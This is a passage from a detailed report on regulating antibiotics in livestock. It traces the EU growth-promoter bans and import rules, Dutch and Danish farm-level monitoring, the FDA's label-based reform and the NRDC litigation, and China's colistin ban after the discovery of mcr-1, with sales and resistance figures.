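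Pfizer, the only company that made virginiamycin, sued. It argued that nobody had shown a single person to have been harmed and that the Council could not overrule its own scientists. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected the claim on 11 September 2002. It relied on the precautionary principle, under which governments may act against a serious risk before science has confirmed how large the risk is, and it set conditions for doing so:

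- The authorities must first obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow.
- They may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and a demand for zero risk is not a sufficient reason either.
- They may depart from their advisers' conclusion if they explain why, using evidence of comparable scientific weight.

The judges found that the Council had met these requirements. There was evidence that resistance genes could move from animal to human bacteria, though the extent was disputed, and resistance might have become irreversible before proof arrived. The judges also took into account that farmers could raise animals without virginiamycin, which mostly saved money when used in feed. A court might weigh a restriction differently if the product saved lives or had no substitute.

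A 2003 regulation banned the four antibiotic growth promoters still on the market, and from 1 January 2006 no EU farmer could use any antibiotic to promote growth. The law exempted drugs against coccidiosis, a parasitic gut disease of poultry, although some of these also kill bacteria. The full ban took effect 20 years after Sweden's and just over 36 years after the Swann report.

### Use, resistance and farm output in Denmark

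Denmark provides the best evidence of what followed because it began monitoring resistance in animals, food and people in 1995. Its producers stopped using growth promoters sooner than the law required. They stopped in broilers (chickens raised for meat) and older pigs during 1998, and in young pigs by the end of 1999. Danish farms used 206 tonnes of antibiotics in 1994, including 116 tonnes of growth promoters. In 2001 they used 94 tonnes and no growth promoters.

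The extent to which prescriptions replaced growth promoters depends on the year chosen for comparison. Prescription use nearly doubled from 48 tonnes in 1996 to 94 tonnes in 2001, but it had also been about 90 tonnes in 1994, before new rules limited vets' profits from selling drugs. Some of the rise came from treating young pigs with diarrhoea, as in Sweden. Even if the whole rise replaced growth promoters, the fall in growth promoter use was more than twice as large.

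Resistance in animals fell sharply for some drugs. Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 that vancomycin resistance in *E. faecium* from Danish broilers had dropped from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at around 20% for several years after avoparcin use ended, because the bacteria carried vancomycin resistance on the same plasmid as resistance to tylosin, which pig farmers were still using. The same kind of genetic linkage had frustrated British doctors over sulphonamides. When tylosin use fell in 1998 and 1999, vancomycin resistance in pigs fell to 6%. Norwegian researchers, however, kept finding vancomycin-resistant enterococci on poultry farms years after those farms had last used avoparcin.

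The cost to farmers was small. An expert panel that WHO convened in 2002 estimated that ending the use of growth promoters raised the cost of producing a Danish pig by about 1%. Broilers needed slightly more feed per kilogram of growth, but savings on antibiotics offset the expense. Aarestrup's group later found that Danish farms had more than halved their antibiotic use per kilogram of pig between 1992 and 2008 while raising more pigs per sow. This shows that a large export industry could prosper without growth promoters, though it doesn't prove they were useless, because better breeding and management explain much of the increase in output. The panel also found that healthy people carried fewer resistant enterococci, but the data could not show that untreatable infections had become less common.

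### The Netherlands and the move to prescriptions

The same EU bans had a very different result in the Netherlands. As growth promoters disappeared, vets prescribed more antibiotics for prevention and treatment, and sales for these uses almost doubled between the late 1990s and 2007. Farms could still add antibiotics to the feed and water of entire barns if a vet signed for them. Piglets weaned early into crowded pens were as likely to fall ill in 2007 as in 1997. Nunan says that many European countries simply replaced one use with the other, and that this was predictable because the animals' living conditions had barely changed.

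Doctors pushed for a second round. From about 2004, Dutch hospitals found that many pig farmers and their families carried a strain of MRSA from their animals. Researchers later found bacteria resistant to important hospital antibiotics on most of the chicken meat they tested. The government responded with targets to cut total sales of farm antibiotics from their 2009 level by 20% by 2011, 50% by 2013 and 70% by 2015. The targets covered every use, so nobody could meet them by relabelling one use as another.

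The government and the livestock industries then began to track each farm's antibiotic use. Each farm had to work with a single vet under contract and enter every prescription in a central database. A new independent body, the Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Authority, used these records to calculate how many days a year an average animal on each farm was under treatment, and compared the farm with others of the same type. Farms in the highest band had to cut their use at once, and those in the middle band had to monitor it. The authority later began to compare vets as well, because some prescribed far more than others for similar farms.

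Dutch sales of veterinary antibiotics fell 58%, from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 206 tonnes in 2015. The Netherlands met its first two targets and missed the third by several years. Resistance in *E. coli* from Dutch livestock declined over the same period, most clearly where use had fallen furthest. The early cuts were probably the easiest, because they removed routine treatments that few animals needed.

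Denmark used a similar method on its pig farms, but with penalties from the state. It had recorded prescriptions by farm since 2000, and in 2010 its food and veterinary authority introduced the Yellow Card scheme. The authority set separate limits on daily doses per 100 pigs for sows with piglets, weaned pigs and pigs being fattened, each at roughly twice the average use. A farmer whose use exceeded the limit over nine months received a yellow card, an order to get below it within the next nine. Inspectors could visit unannounced at the farmer's expense, and the authority could make farmers who still exceeded the limit seek outside advice and eventually keep fewer animals. Antibiotic use per pig fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2011. Much of the drop came after the scheme was announced but before many farmers could have received a card.

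A farmer can stay below a limit on total doses by switching to a more potent drug that needs fewer doses or to one that doctors value more. Since 2016 the authority has therefore multiplied each dose by a weight, which is ten for the drugs most important to human medicine.

### The 2022 restrictions on preventive use

Regulation 2019/6, which has applied across the EU since 28 January 2022, finally restricted preventive use. It forbids routine use of antibiotics and any use to make up for poor hygiene, inadequate husbandry or bad farm management. Vets may prescribe antibiotics preventively only for an individual animal, in exceptional cases where infection is very likely and the consequences would be severe. They may treat a whole group once some of its animals are ill, but only if the disease is likely to spread and no good alternative exists. The EU has also reserved a list of antimicrobials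 for people and banned their use in animals. The table compares the rules by purpose, including the later rule for imports, but omits the reserved drugs.

| Purpose | EU farms, 2006 to January 2022 | EU farms since January 2022 | Imports since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Preventing disease in a healthy group | Allowed on prescription | Banned | Not covered |
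| Treating a group after some animals fall ill | Allowed on prescription | Allowed if spread is likely and no good alternative exists | Not covered |
| Treating a sick animal | Allowed on prescription | Allowed on prescription | Not covered |

The change is difficult to enforce because an inspector can see whether a farm has antibiotics in its feed but can't easily tell whether one sick pig justified treating the whole group. Nunan, who campaigns against the overuse of antibiotics on farms, sees little evidence that governments are applying the new standard properly. According to the European Medicines Agency's *European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (2025), products designed mainly for treating groups made up 86.0% of sales for food-producing animals in 2024, about the same as the year before. One would expect some decline two years after a ban on routine preventive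 treatment of groups, though the figure doesn't prove that farmers are breaking the law, since treating a group can be legal.

The Federation of Veterinarians of Europe (2025) says 12 years of voluntary monitoring contributed to a 50% fall in veterinary antibiotic sales. Sales were lowest in 2022 and rose in both of the next two years. In 2024 they reached 46.1 milligrams per kilogram of food-producing livestock, 5.1% more than in 2023, although the total weight of animals hardly changed. National figures ranged from 1.8 to 112.9 milligrams per kilogram, a much wider spread than for human consumption.

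The EU also has a non-binding goal of halving antimicrobial sales for farmed animals between 2018 and 2030. The EU measures progress using an older method of estimating livestock weight, which gives higher figures. By that method, sales fell 24.3%, from 118.3 in 2018 to 89.6 in 2024. Reaching the target of 59.2 would take a further cut of about a third in six years.

When it announced the 2024 figures in *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU*, the European Medicines Agency said that the long decline might be slowing or reversing, but that stockpiling, disease outbreaks or changes in animal numbers could cause a temporary rise. If farms and wholesalers stockpiled before the rules changed in January 2022, sales that year would be lower than actual use. Stockpiling becomes a less convincing explanation with each further increase, and the agency's *New report provides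 first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), published on 7 December, again reports a recent rise in sales.

Until that report, the EU did not know what quantity of antibiotics each kind of animal received, because wholesalers sell the same product for pigs, cattle and chickens. Governments have had to report use by species since 2024, starting with cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys. In the 2024 data, countries with at least 90% coverage had only 23% of the EU's cattle and 51% of its pigs by weight. Dutch and Danish regulators had farm-level records before they set limits for individual farms, whereas most of the EU adopted limits first and is still building the records.

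### Extending the ban to imports

EU farmers had complained for years that they competed with meat from animals raised on drugs they could not use. Article 118 of Regulation 2019/6 therefore extends two of the EU's bans to imported animals and animal products. Foreign producers supplying the EU may not use antimicrobials to promote growth, and they may not use antimicrobials reserved for people. The rule took effect on 3 September 2026, more than four years after the restrictions on EU farms.

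According to *Brazilian Imports Restrictions*, a notice from the British retailers' trade body, BRC, an exporter's country must be on an official list and each consignment needs an official certificate of compliance. To get on the list, a government sends the European Commission evidence and guarantees for each type of product. The current list, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1189* (2026), has more than 90 countries and territories. It includes 21 that were missing from the first version in 2024, among them India, Indonesia and Nigeria. A country can also qualify by using only raw materials from the EU or from other approved countries, as Colombia does for eggs.

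The system depends on paperwork because laboratory tests at the border cannot verify compliance with the rule. A test may find traces of an antibiotic in a chicken breast, but it cannot show whether the farmer gave the drug to cure the bird or to fatten it. If the farmer stopped the drug early enough before slaughter, the test may find nothing. The Commission therefore has to rely on the exporting government to supervise its farms and feed mills, and it can audit that supervision.

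The rule is also narrower than the obligations on EU farmers. A foreign producer may still give antibiotics to a healthy flock to prevent disease, which is how European producers got around the ban on growth promoters before 2022. And the rule applies only to animals destined for the EU, so an exporter can run separate farms for other markets.

The United States, Argentina and other governments challenged the rule in World Trade Organization committees long before it applied. Critics there argued that the EU was imposing its own farming rules on countries with different conditions. The biggest dispute so far is with Brazil. The Commission removed Brazil from the list for cattle, horses, poultry, farmed fish, honey and casings because it had not received guarantees that the country would comply in time. It did not claim to have found a banned drug in any shipment. The affected trade was worth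 US$1.8 billion in 2025, according to The Rio Times' *EU Plans Brazil Chicken Return After 7 Weeks* (2026).

Losing the market had a quick effect, at least for poultry. Commission auditors, who were already in Brazil when the suspension began, found a gap in the supervision of companies that make additive mixes for poultry feed, and Brazil closed it during the inspection, according to EconoTimes' *EU Postpones Vote on Brazilian Poultry and Honey Export Access* (2026). The auditors concluded in their report of 28 September that the controls on poultry and honey could support the certificates. They did not examine beef because Brazil had not yet given the guarantees needed to start an audit, according to Euronews' *EU suspension of Brazilian meat comes into force, despite negociations* (2026).

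On 21 October the Commission announced that it would propose readmitting Brazilian poultry and honey, but member governments postponed a vote planned for 17 November. Some wanted more information about Brazil's controls, and the Commission promised to answer their questions before another discussion in early December. The Irish Farmers' Association supported the delay, citing doubts about traceability. Its members also compete with Brazilian chicken, which made up 32% of the EU's poultry imports by volume in 2024, and a new trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur will let in more of the region's poultry duty-free. Competitors have good reason to watch for cheating that regulators would miss, but just as much reason to keep raising doubts after an exporter has complied. If governments give in to those doubts, other exporters will have less reason to change how they farm.

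## Limits on growth promoters in the United States

In January 2017, eleven years after the EU's full ban, American farmers lost the right to use medically important antibiotics, which belong to drug classes also used to treat people, to promote growth in livestock. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for both animals and people, first proposed limits in 1977 but never completed that proceeding. It eventually ended the practice by asking drug companies to change their labels.

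### The 1977 proposal

In 1951 the FDA first approved adding antibiotics to animal feed to promote growth. Britain's Swann report prompted the agency to set up a task force in 1970, which concluded two years later that low doses in feed favoured resistant bacteria and that these bacteria were reaching meat. In 1973 the agency gave companies two years to show that such doses did not promote resistance to drugs used in people, but their studies did not satisfy it. In 1977 it therefore formally proposed withdrawing approval for penicillin in feed at doses too low to treat disease, and for most such uses of two tetracyclines. The proposal covered routine disease prevention as well as growth promotion.

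About twenty drug firms, farm organisations and individuals asked for hearings, at which the companies would have had to prove their drugs safe. The FDA agreed in November 1978 but never set a date. The congressional committees that control its budget asked it to wait for more research, the House committee in 1978 and 1980 and the Senate committee in 1981. The FDA complied, although the requests never became law, as Katz (2012) pointed out in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*.

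In 1980 the National Academy of Sciences reported that low doses of antibiotics increased resistance in the bacteria of treated animals, but it reached no firm conclusion about human health and recommended further studies. The drugs stayed on sale in the meantime, so the companies lost nothing by the delay, even though they were formally required to prove the drugs safe.

### *NRDC v. FDA*

In May 2011 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and four other organisations sued the FDA to force it to hold the hearings. The agency responded by denying two petitions, from 1999 and 2005, asking it to withdraw the approvals. In December 2011 it also withdrew the 1977 notices. It argued that the notices were out of date, that formal proceedings against each drug in turn would take many years, and that voluntary measures would be more efficient.

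By law, the FDA must withdraw approval of an animal drug if it "finds", after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that the drug is not shown to be safe. The two sides disagreed about when the FDA makes this finding. Katz, the judge who first heard the case, ruled in March 2012 that the agency had already made it in 1977, and so had to start proceedings and withdraw approval unless the companies proved their drugs safe. In June he also overturned the denial of the petitions, ruling that the cost of hearings and a preference for voluntary measures had no bearing on whether the drugs were safe.

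In July 2014, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed both rulings by two votes to one in *NRDC v. US FDA*. The majority held that a finding is the outcome of a hearing, not the concern that leads to one. Otherwise, judges would have to work out what officials privately believed about a drug and order them to act on it. The FDA was therefore free to decide whether to start or drop a proceeding. The majority declined to say whether the long delay was "politically-inspired foot-dragging or wise caution".

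Katzmann (2014) dissented in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. The law forbids the FDA to approve a new animal drug that is not shown to be safe, and he saw no reason why Congress would have let the agency keep such a drug on the market. He also found it ironic that the FDA called the formal process too slow after failing to begin it for 37 years. As he conceded, both readings of the law are plausible. But under the majority's reading, campaigners can petition the FDA but cannot make it open a withdrawal proceeding.

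### Fluoroquinolones in poultry

The FDA had meanwhile completed one contested withdrawal. In October 2000 it proposed to stop poultry farmers from using fluoroquinolones, a class that includes the important human drug ciprofloxacin. According to FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*, the drugs caused resistance in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, and the resistant bacteria passed to people and endangered their health. Food Engineering reported that Abbott agreed to withdraw its product, but Bayer, which made enrofloxacin, refused and demanded more proof.

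After a formal hearing, the FDA's commissioner ruled against Bayer in July 2005, and the ban on enrofloxacin in poultry took effect that September. The Animal Health Institute's *AHI Statement Regarding Final Decision By The Commissioner On Fluoroquinolones In Poultry* (2005) objected that producers would lose an important tool for treating sick birds. The FDA had banned a treatment for disease while farmers could still buy penicillin to fatten healthy animals. One reason is that the case against enrofloxacin was more specific, involving one class of drug and a well-documented route from chickens to patients.

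According to Bottemiller's *FDA Denies Petition to Ban Certain Antibiotics*, the proceeding took almost five years and cost the FDA about $3.3 million. The FDA later cited these figures as a reason to avoid formal withdrawals. Penicillin and tetracyclines were in many more products, so proceedings against them would have cost more. Still, the 1977 notices had been pending for about seven times as long when the FDA withdrew them.

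Ciprofloxacin resistance in human *Campylobacter* infections was no lower a decade after the ban, though Americans also catch resistant strains abroad. Researchers at Iowa State University had found in 2005 that resistant strains could outcompete susceptible ones even in chickens that received no antibiotics.

### How a voluntary label change became binding

The FDA's voluntary plan relied on the legal force of drug labels. In April 2012, Guidance 209 recommended that farmers use medically important drugs only to treat, control or prevent disease, and only with a vet's involvement. In Guidance 213, issued in December 2013, the FDA asked companies to apply both principles within three years to drugs that farmers mix into feed or water, by removing growth claims from the labels and ending sales without a vet's authorisation. By June 2014, all 26 companies concerned had agreed to take part.

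A farmer now needs a vet's written order, called a veterinary feed directive, to buy feed containing one of these drugs, and a prescription for drugs given in water. Growth use became illegal on every American farm when the last growth claims came off labels in January 2017, without a regulation banning it or any farmer agreeing to stop. As FDA's *Defining Durations of Use for Approved Medically Important Antimicrobial Drugs* (2026) notes, the law prohibits using medicated feed in any way that the label does not allow, and a vet cannot authorise an exception. For drugs in water, vets may depart from the label only to protect an animal's health.

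The companies had good reasons to cooperate. They avoided hearings at which they would have had to prove safety, and they could go on selling the same drugs for disease prevention, which the 1977 notices would largely have ended. The plan also did not cover antibiotics that doctors do not use. Medically important drugs made up only 56% of the antibiotics sold for food animals in 2023, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*. Most of the rest are ionophores, which American cattle farmers may still use for growth, but which the EU allows only against coccidiosis.

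Guidance 213 did not cover injections, tablets or the tubes that farmers use to treat infected udders, and farm shops kept selling some of these over the counter. Guidance 263, which the FDA completed in 2021, asked companies to make them prescription-only by June 2023. Over-the-counter sales have since fallen to zero, according to CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*. These products had accounted for only about 4% of sales by weight, and the change did not narrow the purposes for which a vet may authorise a drug.

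### Sales since 2015

FDA (2024) published annual sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals up to 2023. The 2024 total, the latest in the agency's data, appears in *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis of FDA figures by Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against intensive farming.

| Year | Tonnes sold | Change from previous year | Change from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
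| 2015 | 9,703 | +2.4% | – |
| 2016 | 8,356 | −13.9% | −13.9% |
| 2017 | 5,559 | −33.5% | −42.7% |
| 2018 | 6,032 | +8.5% | −37.8% |
| 2019 | 6,189 | +2.6% | −36.2% |
| 2020 | 6,002 | −3.0% | −38.1% |
| 2021 | 5,990 | −0.2% | −38.3% |
| 2022 | 6,246 | +4.3% | −35.6% |
| 2023 | 6,128 | −1.9% | −36.8% |
| 2024 | 7,097 | +15.8% | −26.9% |

Sales began to fall a year before the new labels were complete, then dropped by a third in the year the labels took full effect. Sales have risen 28% since 2017, undoing more than a third of the original reduction.

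These figures record what companies sold, not what animals received. FDA's *Questions and Answers* explains that a farm may buy drugs and use them years later or not at all. The data also do not distinguish treatment from prevention, and because they measure weight, a switch to a more potent drug looks like a reduction. The United States has no nationally representative system for recording actual use. *Antibiotic Resistance*, a 2017 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the lack of data from individual farms. Danish and Dutch regulators already had such data.

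Without such data, the FDA could only suggest reasons for the 2024 increase. It pointed to outbreaks of avian metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus, in poultry and of bird flu in poultry and dairy cattle. Farmers use antibiotics against the bacterial infections that follow. Total meat output rose by less than 1%, according to *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026) by EWG, an environmental group, so growth in production does not explain the increase. EWG also reported that antibiotic sales for chickens rose by 79%, but chickens accounted for only 4% of the 2024 total, so they explain about an eighth of the overall rise. Even with turkeys included, poultry probably explains no more than a third of it.

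### Preventive use without a time limit

Critics of the reform argue that farmers can continue the old practice and call it prevention. The FDA defines prevention as giving a drug to a group of animals when none has a diagnosed infection but a vet expects one to spread or arrive. Such a dose may also make the animals grow faster, as under Britain's Swann rules. CIDRAP's *FDA issues new guidance on antibiotic use in food-producing animals* reports that nearly 30% of medically important antibiotics for American livestock have at least one approved use with no set duration.

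The clearest example of routine preventive use is tylosin, which feedlots give to cattle to reduce liver abscesses, a common result of feeding them large amounts of grain. The label allows continuous use, and some cattle receive the drug for as long as 100 days. Tylosin is a macrolide, so it can select for resistance to the macrolides that doctors prescribe. European rules in force since 2022 do not allow vets to authorise this kind of routine group prevention.

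If farmers had simply renamed all their growth use, sales would hardly have changed in 2017, because the total counts every purpose. The fall of a third rules out the strongest version of the criticism. A weaker version, that much routine use survived, is harder to dismiss. Farm Forward calculated how sales per kilogram of animal changed between 2016 and 2024:

| Animal | 2016 (mg per kg) | 2024 (mg per kg) | Change |
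|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 20.4 | 9.2 | −55% |
| Cattle | 74.4 | 61.6 | −17% |
| Pigs | 193.4 | 169.1 | −13% |
| Turkeys | 223.5 | 255.0 | +14% |

Cattle and pigs account for 84% of sales. Sales for both have fallen modestly, considering that the reform ended an entire category of use and put the rest under veterinary control. Nobody knows how much of the remaining use is for disease prevention.

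The FDA considers preventive use of antimicrobials necessary for animal health when a vet has identified a real risk, but it accepts that open-ended use is a problem. In February 2026 it published Guidance 273, which asks companies to state on the label how long a vet should normally authorise a drug and the maximum duration allowed. Instructions such as "feed until market weight" would no longer be acceptable. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Defining Durations of Use* (2026), from the chicken industry publication NCC Washington Report, puts the number of affected feed drugs at more than 100. It reports that the limits are missing because the FDA approved many of these drugs decades ago, when companies did not have to determine a duration. The FDA had announced that it intended to close this gap in 2016, about ten years before it published the guidance.

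Guidance 273 is also voluntary. Companies have about three years to comply, after which the FDA will consider formal action if progress is inadequate. Steven Roach of the Food Animal Concerns Trust, one of the groups that sued in 2011, told CIDRAP that the new limits were unlikely to reduce use much, because companies will base them on what the animal needs and not on the risk to people. His coalition had asked for a default maximum of 21 days. The effect will again depend on what the new labels allow, since a maximum as long as a steer's stay in the feedlot would not reduce use.

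American turkey producers attribute their rising antibiotic use to infections that follow avian metapneumovirus. Farm Forward replies that British producers have lived with the virus since the 1980s and still cut antibiotic use in turkeys by 82% between 2014 and 2024. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because British farmers have long had vaccines against the virus, while the strains behind the recent American outbreaks were new to the country. But it shows that turkey producers can manage with far fewer antibiotics once they have other ways to control disease.

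*Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026) reports that more than 60 groups petitioned the FDA in June 2026 to withdraw its approvals for preventive use. Farm Forward, which signed the petition, had received no answer by 21 October. If the agency refuses, the 2014 judgment will make the refusal hard to overturn.

### Company pledges on antibiotic-free meat

Food companies had begun to restrict antibiotics before the labels changed, and the environmental journalists' society SEJ links part of the decline in antibiotic sales to public pressure on the companies. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised in 2014 to sell only chicken raised with "no antibiotics ever", and met that goal in 2019. In 2015 McDonald's chose a looser standard for its American chicken, "no antibiotics important to human medicine", which permits ionophores. Perdue and Tyson, two of the largest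 chicken producers, adopted "no antibiotics ever" for their main brands.

These pledges probably contributed to the steep fall in antibiotic sales for chickens, because the FDA's reform applied equally to pigs and cattle, and use in those animals fell much less. Antibiotic use was also easiest to change in chickens. One company usually owns the birds and supplies their feed from hatching to slaughter, which takes about seven weeks. A beef steer lives much longer and may pass through several owners, any of whom may give it antibiotics. In 2018 McDonald's promised to set targets by the end of 2020 for reducing antibiotic use in its beef supply. It missed that date, and the targets it eventually published concerned "responsible use" and did not commit it to a reduction.

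Some companies have since weakened their chicken pledges. Tyson dropped "no antibiotics ever" from its branded chicken in 2023 and adopted the looser standard. Chick-fil-A did the same in 2024, saying that it might not otherwise find enough chicken of the quality it wanted. Both companies still exclude the drugs that doctors use, so the change matters less for human medicine than the new slogans might suggest. It also cannot directly explain the 79% rise in sales of those drugs for chickens in 2024, unless suppliers broke the new pledges. But it shows that a company can abandon a voluntary limit without a regulator's permission when supply becomes difficult.

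Shoppers also cannot check whether a producer has kept its promise about antibiotic use. In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture reported finding antibiotic residues in about 20% of samples from cattle to be sold as "raised without antibiotics". The department strongly encouraged companies to test their animals but did not require it.

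## China's ban on colistin in animal feed

In July 2016, China's agriculture ministry announced that farmers would have to stop using the antibiotic colistin to make animals grow faster. Doctors rely on colistin when almost nothing else works, and eight months earlier researchers had reported that colistin resistance could spread from one bacterium to another. By the end of 2018, resistance had fallen steeply in Chinese pigs and chickens.

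### From discarded drug to last resort

Doctors began using colistin in the 1950s but largely gave it up because it damaged patients' kidneys and safer drugs became available. Farmers kept using it. In the mid-2000s, bacteria that resist carbapenems began to spread between continents, and doctors returned to colistin despite its toxicity. According to National Geographic's *Last-Ditch Drug Resistance*, doctors now wanted back a drug they had handed over to agriculture.

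Europe had assumed that doctors would never need colistin, the same mistake it had made with avoparcin. The EU's 2006 ban on growth promoters still let farmers use colistin to prevent disease, and the polymyxins, the class that includes colistin, became the fifth best-selling group of antibiotics for European animals. Boudewijn Catry, a Belgian specialist in resistance, told National Geographic that earlier restrictions had contributed to colistin's heavy use, because farmers turned to it after losing drugs that doctors wanted to protect.

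Colistin kills gram-negative bacteria by binding to lipid A, a fatty molecule in their outer membrane, and breaking the membrane open. Before 2015, the only known resistance to colistin came from chromosomal mutations, which often slow a bacterium's growth and pass only to its descendants. A single plasmid transfer could give colistin resistance to bacteria that already resist carbapenems, which could make an infection untreatable.

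### The discovery of *mcr-1*

Liu, Wang and colleagues reported the first plasmid-borne gene for colistin resistance in *Emergence of plasmid-mediated colistin resistance mechanism MCR-1 in animals and human beings* (2015). Their routine tests had shown colistin resistance rising in *E. coli* from Chinese farm animals faster than mutation seemed able to explain. They mixed a resistant strain from a pig farm in Shanghai with susceptible *E. coli*, and between one in ten and one in a thousand of the susceptible cells acquired the resistance. It then took at least eight times as much colistin to stop those cells growing. The gene responsible, *mcr-1*, encodes an enzyme that alters lipid A so that colistin binds to it poorly.

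The plasmid also protected *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, two common causes of hospital infections, although the researchers had to insert it artificially. In infected mice, colistin reduced the number of *E. coli* without the gene more than a thousandfold, but the number with the gene only slightly more than tenfold.

Liu and colleagues then looked for *mcr-1* in bacteria from pigs, meat and hospital patients.

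| Source | Years | Samples tested | Samples with *mcr-1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* from pigs at slaughter | 2012–14 | 804 | 166 (20.6%) |
| *E. coli* from retail pork and chicken | 2011–14 | 523 | 78 (14.9%) |
| *E. coli* from hospital patients | 2014 | 902 | 13 (1.4%) |
| *K. pneumoniae* from hospital patients | 2014 | 420 | 3 (0.7%) |

In chicken meat, the share rose from 4.9% in 2011 to 28.0% in 2014. Because the gene was much more common in animals than in patients, the researchers concluded that it had probably spread from animals to people. Their samples cannot show a national rate because the pigs came from four southern provinces, the meat from one city and the patients from two hospitals.

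Colistin use explains the spread of *mcr-1* better than its origin. Later studies found the gene in bacteria from Chinese poultry from the 1980s, according to *The First Report of mcr-1-Carrying Escherichia coli Originating from Animals in Serbia*. According to *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*, Chinese farms began using colistin widely in feed only in 2009. The gene became common shortly afterward.

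### From publication to a general ban

The paper appeared on 18 November 2015, and researchers soon found *mcr-1* in stored samples from Denmark, England and other countries. The Chinese government began a review almost at once. Timothy Walsh, a British co-author, hoped colistin's use in feed would end within weeks. He and his Chinese colleagues spent the following months discussing the risks with the government, according to IBF's *UK-China collaboration informs animal feed antibiotic ban*.

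The ministry announced its decision on 26 July 2016, after its own assessment of the drug's safety. FAO's *Announcement No. 2428 of the Ministry of Agriculture* summarises the order. The withdrawal began on 1 November 2016 and the ban was complete by the end of April 2017, just over 17 months after the paper was published.

China then banned other growth promoters. In January 2018, its Ministry of Agriculture, in *中华人民共和国农业部公告 第2638号* (2018), ordered companies to stop making olaquindox and two arsenic compounds that May, and farms to stop using them a year later. In July 2019, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs banned all growth-promoting feed additives except traditional Chinese medicines in *中华人民共和国农业农村部公告 第194号* (2019). Drug makers had to stop producing them from January 2020, feed mills had to stop adding them that July, and sellers had until the end of the year to clear their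 stocks. China moved from its colistin ban to a general ban in less than four years, while the EU had taken almost nine to move from suspending avoparcin to banning all antibiotic growth promoters.

The general ban had the same gap as the American reform. If a product was approved both for promoting growth and for preventing or treating disease, the ministry removed only the growth use. Drugs against coccidiosis also remained legal in feed.

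### Resistance before and after

In 2020, two research teams published before-and-after studies of the colistin ban. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*, combined industry figures with national surveillance and their own samples from farms and hospitals. They took animal samples from 23 provinces and municipalities and tested healthy people attending routine hospital examinations.

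| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colistin premix produced | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) |
| Sales of premix | $71.5 million (2015) | $8.0 million (2018) |
| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) |
| Healthy people carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |
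| Hospital *E. coli* infections resistant to colistin | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) |

Premix is colistin diluted with a filler, so its tonnage is higher than the amount of drug it contains. The 2015 premix sold for about $2.60 a kilogram, while a market forecast cited by Liu and colleagues valued farm colistin at about $19 a kilogram, so most of the premix's weight was probably filler. *Bacterial resistance findings prompts China ban on animal feed antibiotic*, an account by the British government's research funder, UKRI, credits the ban with removing more than 24,000 tonnes of colistin, but that figure matches the fall in premix and so overstates the amount of drug.

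The other team, led from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, visited 66 pig farms in 14 provinces from October to December 2016 and again in 2017 and 2018. The share of pig samples with *mcr-1* fell from 45% in 2016 to 19% in 2018. In Guangzhou, where the team also sampled people, food and the environment, it fell from 19% to 5%. The withdrawal began in November 2016, so the decline may have started before the first visits ended, in which case these figures understate it.

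Colistin-resistant infections were already rare in patients before the ban. Their share fell by about a fifth afterward, while resistance in pigs fell by 85%. The Guangzhou team found that the strains infecting hospital patients were genetically distinct from most others and seemed less affected by the ban. Chinese hospitals had meanwhile started using colistin, which could have offset part of the benefit.

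Neither study could show exactly when the decline began, because each had only two or three points in time. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a monthly series from 13,630 stool samples. Fewer than 3% of inpatients carried *mcr-1* before late 2013. The share peaked in October 2016, began to fall in November, when the first restrictions applied, and dropped sharply after the full ban. From August 2018 it fluctuated around 5.3%, still higher than before late 2013.

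This timing is the best evidence that the ban caused the decline, but it is less precise than it looks. The researchers averaged the data over three months at a time and filled in seven missing months, so they could not reliably date a change to a single month.

None of these studies had a comparison group of similar Chinese farms that kept using colistin, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, African swine fever reached China in August 2018 and destroyed a large part of the pig herd, which might have affected the bacteria people carried in 2019. *Occurrence of mcr-1 and mcr-2 colistin resistance genes in porcine Escherichia coli* reports that the share of *E. coli* carrying *mcr-1* also fell in sick pigs from Germany and other European countries, where China's ban did not apply, from 10.4% in 2010–17 to 2.4% in 2018–20. But these pigs are a poor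 control group because the laboratory had changed how it grew its samples and European regulators were urging vets to use less colistin.

*mcr-1* may also have declined because it slows bacterial growth, as Wang and colleagues themselves suggested, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020). But the gene also slowed growth before the ban, when it was spreading rapidly, so this effect cannot explain the reversal without a fall in colistin use. It more plausibly explains why colistin resistance fell so much faster than sulphonamide resistance had in Britain.

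Liu and colleagues had expected the gene to persist even without colistin, because the plasmid carrying it survived 14 days of laboratory growth without the drug. But they had not grown bacteria with the gene in competition with bacteria without it, where a fitness cost would put the carriers at a disadvantage.

### Where *mcr-1* persists

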